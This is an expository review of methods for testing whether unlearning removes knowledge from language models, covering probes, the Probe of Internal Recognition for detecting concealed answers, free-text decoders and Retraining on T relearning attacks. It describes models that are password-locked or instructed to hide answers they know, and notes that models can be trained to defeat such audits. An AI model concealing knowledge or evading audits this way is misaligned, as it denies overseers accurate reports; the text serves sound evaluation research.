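Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They fitted probes to the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that it kept in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but their selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's term for the real score minus the control score, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the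 larger one.

Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, because a word's control tag never changes, whereas the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a network with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Changing the network should have made no difference if the score depended only on the probe, so a control score also reflects how easily the activations let the probe tell one word from another.

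*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used hidden vectors from different positions to predict whether a model would succeed at a task. A probe could do this by identifying a vector's position and predicting the usual success rate there. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels within each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the vectors and the labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

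For isolated dates, fitting the probe on some facts and testing it on others already prevents it from succeeding by memorizing answers, which is the problem control tasks measure. The probe can still learn a general rule that also covers the tested facts.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in image recognition, where general rules help a lot. The researchers took classifiers for ten kinds of object, removed one kind by various unlearning methods, and fitted a linear probe on all ten with the correct labels. The probe identified the removed kind 98.2% of the time in the original network and 45.1% of the time in a network retrained without it (guessing would give about 10%). In the retrained network, the probe had learned the missing kind from its own fitting data, using features the network had developed for the other nine. After one unlearning method, Boundary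 Shrink, the probe scored 49.4%, which is close to the retrained network's score but would suggest that much knowledge remained if compared only with guessing.

A network with random weights takes less compute to produce than a never-trained control, which is a network trained on everything except the target knowledge. But the random network lacks the useful features of a trained network, so a probe that exploits those features can beat this baseline even when the target knowledge is absent. The never-trained control is therefore a more appropriate baseline.

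Prompts are the other source of false positives. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked yes-or-no questions about one object. Linear probes on the residual stream could also read the colours, materials and number of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy, though no question concerned them. A model's activations apparently retain most of what its input contains, so if a prompt mentions the WHO's 75th anniversary in 2023, a probe could read the founding year, 1948, whether or not the weights store it. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

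A probe can even detect which model its activations come from. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned models to hold a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, including on prompts about unrelated subjects. But activations from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the fitting and the test data. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that a probe could therefore have predicted the word by detecting other traces of that model's fine-tuning.

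### Probe of Internal Recognition

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a method from criminal investigation to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that lacks it. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner presents the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto's Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) looks for a similar difference in a model's activations on multiple-choice questions. For the year the WHO was founded, the options might be 1946, 1947, 1948 and 1949. The prompt contains the right year but doesn't mark it, so the probe is used to identify from the activations which option the model treats as correct.

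For each question $q$, PIR takes the activation vector $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. The experimenter collects a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly and computes a direction from them:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \left( x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q - 1} \sum_{j \ne c(q)} x_{q,j} \right)$$

Here $c(q)$ is the correct option and $k_q$ is the number of options. Within each question, the formula subtracts the average vector of the distractors from the vector of the correct option, which removes much of what the options have in common, such as their topic. It then averages these differences over all the questions. To read a new question, PIR projects each option onto this direction and picks the highest score:

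$$r_j = \langle x_{q,j}, w \rangle, \qquad \hat{c} = \arg\max_j r_j$$

This decoder uses a single direction instead of a matrix, and it reached an accuracy of 0.82 on the open model Gemma-2-9b with ten known questions. With so few examples, chance is a bigger concern than memorisation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested similar directions against both random labels and random directions. The scores of the two controls differed more in spread than in average, so comparing a direction's score with a control's average alone could be misleading.

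PIR's main baseline is its accuracy on questions that the model does not know. Clues in the wording of the options can help with those questions too, so this baseline was often somewhat above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Questions the model knows may still contain more of these clues than questions it doesn't. Dingeto checked for this on one model by decoding the answers from the text alone, which scored 0.30, compared with 0.82 for PIR.

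PIR identified the right answer at rates well above the baseline in every kind of concealment Dingeto tried. Its accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 on eight models from five families that were instructed to answer contrary to their knowledge, against baselines of 0.28 to 0.40. Its accuracy was higher on two versions of Gemma-2-9b built by other researchers, where the baseline was near 0.30. One version was password-locked, meaning it answers correctly only when the prompt contains a password, and the other was circuit-broken, meaning its training had disrupted its internal processing of a chosen subject.

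| Model | Treatment | PIR accuracy before | PIR accuracy after | 95% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | Password-locked | – | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Circuit-broken | – | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9b | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
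| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.58 |

After unlearning, accuracy fell to about the unknown-item baseline of 0.35 in Gemma and Qwen, and fell less far in Zephyr. A stricter reanalysis of the Gemma result, which accounted for the choice of layer, gave an accuracy of 0.300 against a baseline of 0.339. A positive control scored 0.751, so the readout was still working. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, accuracy on that subject fell to 0.34. The unlearning clearly affected other subjects too, with accuracy falling from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry, though both remained readable.

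Dingeto also checked whether PIR relied only on the model's output. When a model lies about a question with two options, a probe can identify the right answer by detecting the model's reply and selecting the other option. A probe of this kind scored 0.985, but fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. PIR passed that test. Dingeto also added PIR's direction to the activations at a wrong option, which made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore uses this direction, at least to some extent, when it answers.

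For deployed models, whose right answers the auditor may not know, Dingeto compares the option that PIR picks with the option $\hat{y}$ that the model outputs:

$$D = \max_j \tilde{r}_j - \tilde{r}_{\hat{y}}$$

The tilde marks a direction taken from the model's checkpoint before the suspected change. A large $D$ suggests that the model represents one answer as correct but outputs another. This score separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.892 for the password-locked model and 0.848 for the circuit-broken one. Adding measures of the model's output raised the AUCs to 0.929 and 0.899.

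Dingeto distinguishes concealment from erasure by whether a capability can be recovered at inference time, when the model's weights are not being changed. A capability is concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and counts as erased if none can. This definition classes RMU and NPO as erasure, although Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. In the terms used for the WHO date, "erased" here means unavailable when the model runs with its present weights, not absent from the weights. Dingeto also describes a PIR score at the baseline as evidence that the knowledge is gone, which holds only in this limited sense.

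Another limit is that the method needs a list of candidate answers. For questions without options, Dingeto reconstructed the list from the model's samples. When a model was trained to conceal its answers to such questions, PIR scored 0.74, only slightly above the 0.68 from the text alone. PIR also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, since both give a score near the baseline. The clearest evidence that the drop is specific to one subject comes from a single RMU run, because the externally produced checkpoints had lost other knowledge as well. Developers can also train a model to defeat the readout, so a low score is informative only if the model wasn't trained to produce one.

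### Decoders that write out the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about RMU with the free-text decoders described earlier. Their theoretical argument consists of two bounds. Let $S$ be the sensitive content of an answer, $R$ the final hidden vector, $Z$ the output token and $C$ the text up to that point. Then, under the assumptions of the theorem,

$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

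The quantity $\mu_S$ is the average position of the hidden vector along one direction, given the content, and $\tau^2$ is the random variation along the same direction. The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far a step in that direction changes the output scores relative to one another. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output layer hides the signal completely, as in the case described earlier.

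The lower bound applies to content that varies continuously. For a choice between 1948 and 1949, $\mu_S$ has only two possible values, so its entropy power is zero and the lower bound on the information is also zero. Only experiments can show whether unlearned models contain knowledge hidden in this way.

Each decoder started as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer. On each of three benchmarks, the researchers trained it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. For TOFU, they used Llama-3.2-1B and a forget set of 400 questions about 20 invented authors. For MUSE-News, which has 100 news articles to continue and 100 questions about the news, they used Llama 2 7B. For WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B, rewrote the biology questions without their answer options, and had another language model grade each answer from 1 to 4.

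On WMDP, RMU looked best in the usual multiple-choice test because it had the lowest accuracy, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it was substantially more vulnerable than both in the free-text test. The outputs of models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference were graded near the bottom of the scale, but decoders still recovered a good deal of information from the models' activations.

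On MUSE, unlearning with NPO cut the score for repeating articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3, but decoders still recovered significant amounts of the text from several layers. On questions about the news, the unlearned models' ordinary outputs still scored between 38.7 and 53.4, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. Decoders scored higher in the final layers, but these models had never appeared to forget most of the content.

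The same caution applies to TOFU, where 26.7% of the original model's answers contained the right information, compared with 15.6% to 22.4% after unlearning with existing methods. With 64 answers sampled per question, the leakage score for RMU rose to 96.7, above the original model's 84.3. So the RMU model still produced much of the target content without a probe, although a score above the original's suggests that some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

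The experiment's main weakness is its baseline. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the decoders' scores with the unlearned models' outputs, which doesn't show how much the decoders learned from the 80% of the forget set used for training. TOFU has about 20 questions per author. Unless the split keeps each author's questions together, a decoder can learn about an author from the answers in the training set and use this on the test questions. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained on TOFU without the forget set still answered a considerable portion of the forgotten questions correctly. Some answers can therefore be guessed from the benchmark's style.

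*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) independently supports the general finding. It examined 398 public unlearned models, covering eight methods. In most of them, the target knowledge was well above the level of internal accessibility found in models trained only on the retained data. The paper is also relevant to PARS, the remedy proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, which trains the model against its own probes. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, training against the audit score lowered the score but increased later recovery of the knowledge. PARS did better than this. After brief retraining, its score for word-for-word recall on MUSE was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning.

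### Why the two studies disagree about RMU

The choice of unlearning method or benchmark can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biology questions. Their results in that case also conflict less than they seem to. PIR's accuracy fell to 0.46, still clearly above guessing, so it too picked up some remaining signal or clues in the questions. Accuracy fell all the way to guessing in Gemma and Qwen, which Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test.

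The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the different results. A test at one fixed layer could have missed the signal, since PIR worked best in Gemma at layer 24 of 43 and fell back toward the baseline near the output. But Dingeto searched across the layers, and Li and colleagues reported near-chance results at every layer for their own linear probes.

The decoders differ more. Reisizadeh and colleagues define theirs as a single linear map followed by softmax, like a linear probe, so the usual contrast between weak linear probes and strong generative ones doesn't capture the difference. Their decoder is much larger, with about 131 million parameters for Llama 2 7B, and it starts from an output layer that can already turn activations into words. It also writes its answer token by token. The model processes the text written so far and computes new activations, so one correct word can make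 the next easier to find.

The tests also measure different things. PIR detects a common mark of correctness on an option in the prompt. A direction fitted on WMDP questions has an accuracy of 0.815 on MMLU questions, so this mark is not tied to a subject. RMU could stop the model from marking the right option and still leave parts of the answer's content in its activations, which a free-text decoder would detect and PIR would not. This explanation fits the results, but the free-text decoders could instead have earned partial credit for general biology that they had learned from their training questions. Running both kinds of decoder on the same RMU models, and on a model trained without the topic, would show which explanation is right.

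Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Spiridonov and colleagues describe one camp that prefers the simplest probes, so that success reflects the activations, and another that prefers the most powerful, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the activations. For testing a claim that unlearning has removed something, a powerful probe is safer, provided the same probe is also run on a suitable control.

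### What a null result rules out

If a probe fails on the tested facts in an unlearned model but succeeds on facts the model still knows, then a probe of that kind, trained on that amount of data, can't read the tested facts better than the baseline from those layers and positions on those prompts. Without that success, the failure may only mean that the probe doesn't work on this model. For example, with PIR, a few very large activation values in Gemma-3 held accuracy down to 0.389, and it rose to 0.735 after Dingeto rescaled them.

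A null result on a group of facts also does not show that every one of them is unreadable. For Qwen after RMU, the interval for PIR's accuracy extended to 0.41, and the baseline was 0.35. If PIR always reads an answer that is still there and scores 0.35 on the rest, an accuracy of 0.41 would mean that about 9% of the answers were still readable. A developer who needs to remove one particular fact therefore has to test that fact with many prompts.

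One decoder may succeed where another has failed. Bersia and Gaintseva studied activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For one group of models with secret words, an oracle trained on ordinary activations named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on models with that same secret word named it in only 35%, even though a linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle. An auditor with only the second kind of oracle would have wrongly concluded that most of the words were missing.

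A null result also doesn't rule out that the knowledge is present in activations that a different prompt would produce, or in those that the model would compute after a change to its weights. PIR's low scores on RMU models are therefore compatible with Deeb and Roger's recovery of knowledge from such models by retraining them.

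## Testing weights by retraining on related facts

To find out whether a model's weights still hold a fact that no longer shows in its activations, researchers usually fine-tune the model a little and check whether the fact comes back. But the model also learns from fine-tuning, so if it then gives the WHO's founding year, it may have recovered the year from its old weights or learned it from the new data.

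### Relearning time and relearning from few samples

The older tests fine-tune an unlearned model on the removed facts themselves. Relearning time is the number of training steps the model needs before its accuracy on those facts reaches a chosen level. Few-sample relearning instead limits the number of training examples and measures how much accuracy returns. Deeb and Roger cite work from 2020 to 2024 that uses these measures, and accept that very quick recovery of accuracy is evidence that the facts were not removed.

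Their main objection is that the measures have no reliable baseline. Suppose an unlearned model answers 1948 again after 20 steps of training on text that includes the date. A model that had never learned the date might also need about 20 steps, because a short sentence is easy to memorise. Without measuring the second model, a researcher can't tell whether the first recovered the date or learned it anew. A developer can also train a model so that all fine-tuning on a subject is slow, which lengthens relearning time whether or not the knowledge is still there.

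Some recent papers include a baseline model that never saw the removed data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) unlearns a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tunes the resulting models on a random tenth of the removed data. It fine-tunes a model trained only on the retained data in the same way. Extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only the first few words of an answer to produce the rest, stayed low throughout in the baseline model but rebounded sharply after ordinary RMU. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes on the whole forget set of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and also compares the results with a retrained model. Models unlearned with its own method regained the removed answers more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but faster than the retrained model learned them. Such a baseline is practical when the facts entered the model in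 a short fine-tuning phase. For facts from the original training, known as pretraining, it would require repeating pretraining without them.

Relearning time can mislead even with a baseline, because a model can learn more slowly than one starting from random weights for reasons unrelated to what it has stored. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels, then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted. The researchers then retrained the networks on the original grammar and counted the steps until they used the deleted rules at a rate of 0.45 (the grammar itself uses them at a rate of 0.5). Networks that had been fine-tuned for longer needed more steps. At the lowest level of the grammar, fine-tuned networks needed more steps than networks that started from random weights, because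 they first had to undo the suppression of the deleted rules.

Another way to limit new learning is to retrain on so little data that it could not contain the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result in which Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on five examples from the retained data. The model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can't state the answers to more than a thousand questions. But a small sample also makes the test weaker, since some hidden knowledge might need more training to reappear. Using more of the removed material would strengthen the test but increase the risk of teaching the answers.

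### Retraining on one group of facts and testing on another

Deeb and Roger's test, Retraining on T (RTT), avoids this trade-off by training on one set of removed facts and testing on another. The developer lists facts that the model can state correctly, none of which can be inferred from the others, and applies the unlearning method to all of them. A random split divides the facts into a training group, T, and a test group, V. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. For example, T could include the years Pac-Man was released (1980) and Juan Carlos I became king (1975), while V includes the year the WHO was founded (1948). Nothing in T implies the WHO date, so the tester can train thoroughly on a large T without giving away the answer.

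Retraining on the Pac-Man fact can bring back the WHO fact because the developer unlearned both together, and many methods do so by making one broad change, such as a general tendency to get dates wrong. Training on T reinforces correct answers to such questions, which reverses the change for V as well. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compares the weight updates for different facts in a small Llama model and estimates that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Retraining on Madrid would then repair much of the damage to Paris.

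Deeb and Roger state the developer's goal as a contest with an attacker who has the weights and T:

$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\; \max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $U_{T\cup V}(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning both groups, and the expectation averages over random splits. The best method $U^*$ leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the most effective recovery procedure. RTT is one possible recovery procedure, so its score is only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

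The test works only if training on T does not improve accuracy on V in a model that knows neither group of facts. Experimenters can check this on a model that never learned either group.

### Datasets, methods and formats

Deeb and Roger built four datasets in 2024. Three cover knowledge from pretraining, and the fourth consists of made-up facts that they first taught the model.

| Dataset | Facts to remove | Source of the knowledge | Material to retain |
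|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the twentieth century and their years | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Questions from five of ten groups of academic subjects | Pretraining | The other five groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions with little overlap | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and years of birth | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

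Each dataset has five splits of 157 facts. Four splits, or 628 facts, serve as T and the fifth as V. For MMLU, each group of subjects goes entirely into T or V, so that the two cover different fields. The researchers ran every test with two choices of V and averaged the results. With 314 answers, the 95% margin of error is at most about 5.5 percentage points.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference and RMU, both described earlier, and random incorrect answer (RIA). RIA fine-tunes the model on false statements, one for each wrong option. For example, separate statements might say that the WHO was founded in 1946, in 1947 and in 1949. In the main results, unlearning was allowed to reduce accuracy on the retained material by at most 5% of its original value.

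Unlearning used ordinary sentences written by GPT-4o, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975". Retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 for this fact. A method that only damages the model's handling of one kind of text will fail after this change of format, as it should, because unlearning is meant to remove the fact in every format. Gradient difference worked best when every stage used multiple-choice questions and the training penalised only the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was merely related to the tested facts.

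### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarise each test with a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The original model goes through the same retraining, because practice with the question format can raise its score too. For example, if the unlearned model scores 72% after retraining and the original model scores 80%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%.

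This figure is somewhat too high, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 47/55, or about 85%. If each model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 80% means that the original model knows about 73% of the answers and gets the other 7 points by guessing on the rest. By the same reasoning, the unlearned model can produce about 63% of the answers from knowledge, which is about 85% of what the original knows.

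The 25% expected from guessing may be too low a floor. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never seen the random birthdays, and the highest accuracy they obtained was 31.2%. Part of the excess over 25% could be luck, because this was the best result they could get. In the invented example, a model that scores 31% without any knowledge of the facts would have an uncorrected recovery rate of 31/80, or 39%. Subtracting 31 points instead of 25 only lowers the example's high recovery rate from 85% to 84%, but the choice of floor matters much more for low rates, where an apparent recovery of a third or more may be no recovery.

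*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the recovery rate differently, so its figures are not comparable with those above. It tests recovery without retraining, and its rate is the share of successfully unlearned questions that the model answers correctly afterwards. A model that has lost nine facts and regains three scores 33%, however many other facts it never lost.

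### Facts from pretraining come back

On the three pretrained datasets, RMU and gradient difference lowered the model's accuracy substantially, while RIA lowered it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level in every case, with recovery rates of at least 88%. Since T did not contain the answers, most of them must have remained in the weights.

Deeb and Roger also tested stronger unlearning. For RMU on the Years dataset, they increased the strength until the model's accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the dates. Retraining often recovered them even when the researchers dropped the retained material from the unlearning objective. So the need to preserve other knowledge does not explain why the methods failed to remove the dates.

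RTT also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had supplied, even though their linear probes had done little better than chance on RMU models.

Later evaluations mostly agree about the older methods. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods brought accuracy on the removed material below 0.4, compared with about 0.35 for guessing. Accuracy rose above 0.45 after one pass of training on similar but distinct material, and to around 0.5 after five. Accuracy on the retained material rose too, so some of the gain may come from a general repair of the model. With the paper's own method, accuracy on the removed material stayed below 0.4.

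*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* used the same design as RTT on Llama 3.1 8B, with 80% of the facts in T and 20% in V. It also tested newer methods, including Sondej and Yang's CIR. The last column of the table shows CIR combined with both a loss that disrupts the output of the feed-forward steps and the paper's own technique, MCU.

| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After RMU and retraining | After the newer combination and retraining |
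|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 26.4% |

After retraining, the RMU model's scores on dates and cybersecurity returned to about 94% and 95% of the original model's, in line with the 2024 result. The original model was not retrained, so these percentages are not exactly recovery rates. On biology, the figure was only 78%, but RMU had also reduced the model's score on MMLU, the general test, from 65.1% to 45.5%. The model may have failed to recover biology facts because it had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

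The newer combination ended near chance on all three sets and kept MMLU at 63.8% or higher. On Years, it scored slightly below the 31.2% that a model without the facts reached on the birthdays. These results qualify the general claim that unlearning leaves pretrained facts easy to recover, which was a fair summary of the methods available in 2024.

Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for the difference. They ran 50 unlearning runs on cybersecurity questions and noted how far accuracy had fallen when the model's error on retained text first rose by 0.1%. Retraining on other facts usually reversed the forgetting that came after that point, but none of the forgetting before it. They attribute Deeb and Roger's results to the 5% disruption allowed in those experiments. The comparison is loose, since Deeb and Roger limited the loss of accuracy rather than the rise in text-prediction error, but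 the explanation fits their finding that applying RMU more strongly did not help. With disruption limited to 0.1%, the best of the older methods that Sondej and Yang tested lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Facts learned by fine-tuning

On the random birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and RIA had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate of 35% would mean an accuracy only a few points above the 31.2% of a model that had never seen them. By this test, gradient difference and RIA had removed most of the information.

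In an earlier version, Deeb and Roger reported that RTT also recovered the birthdays. That dataset contained a few duplicate names with different years of birth. They found the error after a reviewer's question, and the result changed when they replaced the duplicates. Readers who know only the first version may believe that RTT undid every method on every dataset.

Another experiment by Deeb and Roger makes it less likely that the low rates arose because RTT works badly on birthdays. They taught a model the birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers, so that the information stayed in the weights, and unlearned some of the birthdays by adjusting only the second half. The model had to keep other birthdays from the same dataset, so it could not suppress every answer about a birthday. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays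 it was meant to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. RTT quickly raised the 35% to 83%. This shows that RTT can recover birthdays hidden in this way, though it is unclear whether facts would be hidden similarly in a naturally trained model.

Deeb and Roger suspect instead that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A developer who kept a copy of the weights from before the fine-tuning could remove the birthdays perfectly by restoring that copy. The restored weights would be independent of the invented years, as the strict criterion requires. No such copy exists for the WHO date, which the model learned alongside everything else.

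Experiments on models that process pictures and text support this distinction. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made two models unlearn real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining, and invented ones added by fine-tuning. With identical settings, accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always removes some other knowledge too, whereas removing fine-tuned knowledge need not, because one can restore the weights from before fine-tuning. They measured how fast the models forgot but not whether the knowledge returned, so the experiment is evidence about the explanation more than about RTT itself.

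Facts learned through fine-tuning don't always disappear when a model unlearns them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a Llama 2 model about TOFU's 200 invented authors and then made it unlearn ten of them. They tested whether it could give those ten authors' full names from a place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors. A second contained questions in the same form as the test, but about authors the model had not unlearned. The second set consistently brought back more names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set recovered no names, even after much retraining, while the second recovered names after only a few updates.

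This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights. The model had to write each name exactly, without options to choose from, and a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti does not follow from facts about an author born in Taipei. The less effective retraining set even contained the missing names in some of its questions. The result therefore limits what we can infer from the birthdays. The result may depend on format, because Yoon and colleagues retrained the model on questions with the same structure as those it had unlearned, while Deeb and Roger moved from sentences to multiple-choice questions.

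The same experiments are also relevant to the choice of text for a relearning test. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reported that recovery is stronger when the retraining text overlaps more with the removed material. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the retraining sets were, from most to least overlap, paragraphs about Harry, general text about wizards and magic, and meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the larger sets had given models more training updates. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and the filler did about as well as the paragraphs about Harry. Filler teaches nothing about Harry Potter, so this too suggests that the knowledge was in the weights. However, the score measures how many words an answer shares with the original model's answer,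 so it could also rise because the model had returned to writing fluently.

### When the training facts help with the test facts

RTT's main requirement is that T reveals nothing about V, and it is easy to violate without noticing. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors described in the benchmark. Its accuracy on held-out questions improved significantly, even though it could not have learned about those authors in pretraining. They attribute the improvement to patterns across the whole benchmark. It may also have occurred because the held-out questions concerned some of the same people, since there are ten questions per author. In either case, the same gain in an unlearned model would look like recovery.

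WMDP has a similar weakness. Sondej and Yang looked at the cybersecurity questions that a model answered better after retraining on other questions. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of these 21 questions, compared with one of the seven others they examined. Some answers also follow from the wording of the question. One question asks about the purpose of an option called "max_len" in a software-testing tool, and the answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Retraining may teach a model to notice such clues, and removing near-duplicate questions, as Deeb and Roger did, does not remove them. The samples are too small to show how much this improves the model's answers, but the results are a reason to give more weight to the dates in Years than to WMDP.

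Recovery can also depend on how the tester reads the answer. Feng and colleagues scored the same retrained models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they took the most probable letter from A to D as the answer, but often did not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially after unlearning with NPO, a method that trains the model to treat the removed answers as undesirable. A model might similarly pick 1948 from four options after retraining but fail to produce it when asked without options. Picking it reliably would still show that the weights contain the date, provided the options give no clues, but it would be weaker evidence of how useful the model is to someone without a list of candidates.

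Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information their procedure could have added to the model, and report results in several formats. For RTT, the most direct check is to run the same retraining on a model that never learned either group of facts, as Deeb and Roger did for the birthdays.

### Why success counts for more than failure

If T and V are independent, a single procedure that achieves high accuracy on V is enough to show that the information was in the weights. A failure shows only that one procedure did not work. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. Retraining on T would then uncover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden, because RTT relies on a shared change and there would be none. Developers can also make a model resist fine-tuning, in which case poor recovery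 is due to that resistance.

General damage can have the same effect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained every Llama 3.1 8B model in its WMDP experiments. Where unlearning had mainly changed the target topic, retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. Models whose general behaviour had changed recovered little because they had largely stopped working. Without a test of other abilities, unlearning would appear to have removed the most from these broken models.

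That explanation does not fit the near-chance scores of the newer combination, since those models kept their general knowledge, but the scores are still ambiguous. The researchers designed MCU to change the activations in directions that retraining on similar facts tends not to restore. If it works as they describe, RTT would fail because the change is hard to reverse, and traces of the dates could remain in the weights. Sondej and Yang's results are ambiguous in the same way. The forgetting they produced survived retraining on other facts, which makes it more durable than RMU's, but they did not compare weights from training histories with different answers, as the strict criterion would require. A low recovery rate is best reported with the procedures tried, the model's score on retained knowledge and the score expected from a model never trained on the facts.

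### Skills do not divide into independent facts

RTT is hard to apply to skills because practice on one part of a skill helps with the rest. A model that has learned to multiply 12 by 13 and many similar pairs should do better on 14 by 17, even if it had never multiplied before. Training any capable model on some multiplication problems (T) would therefore improve its performance on the others (V), so the improvement would be little evidence of what its weights contained beforehand.

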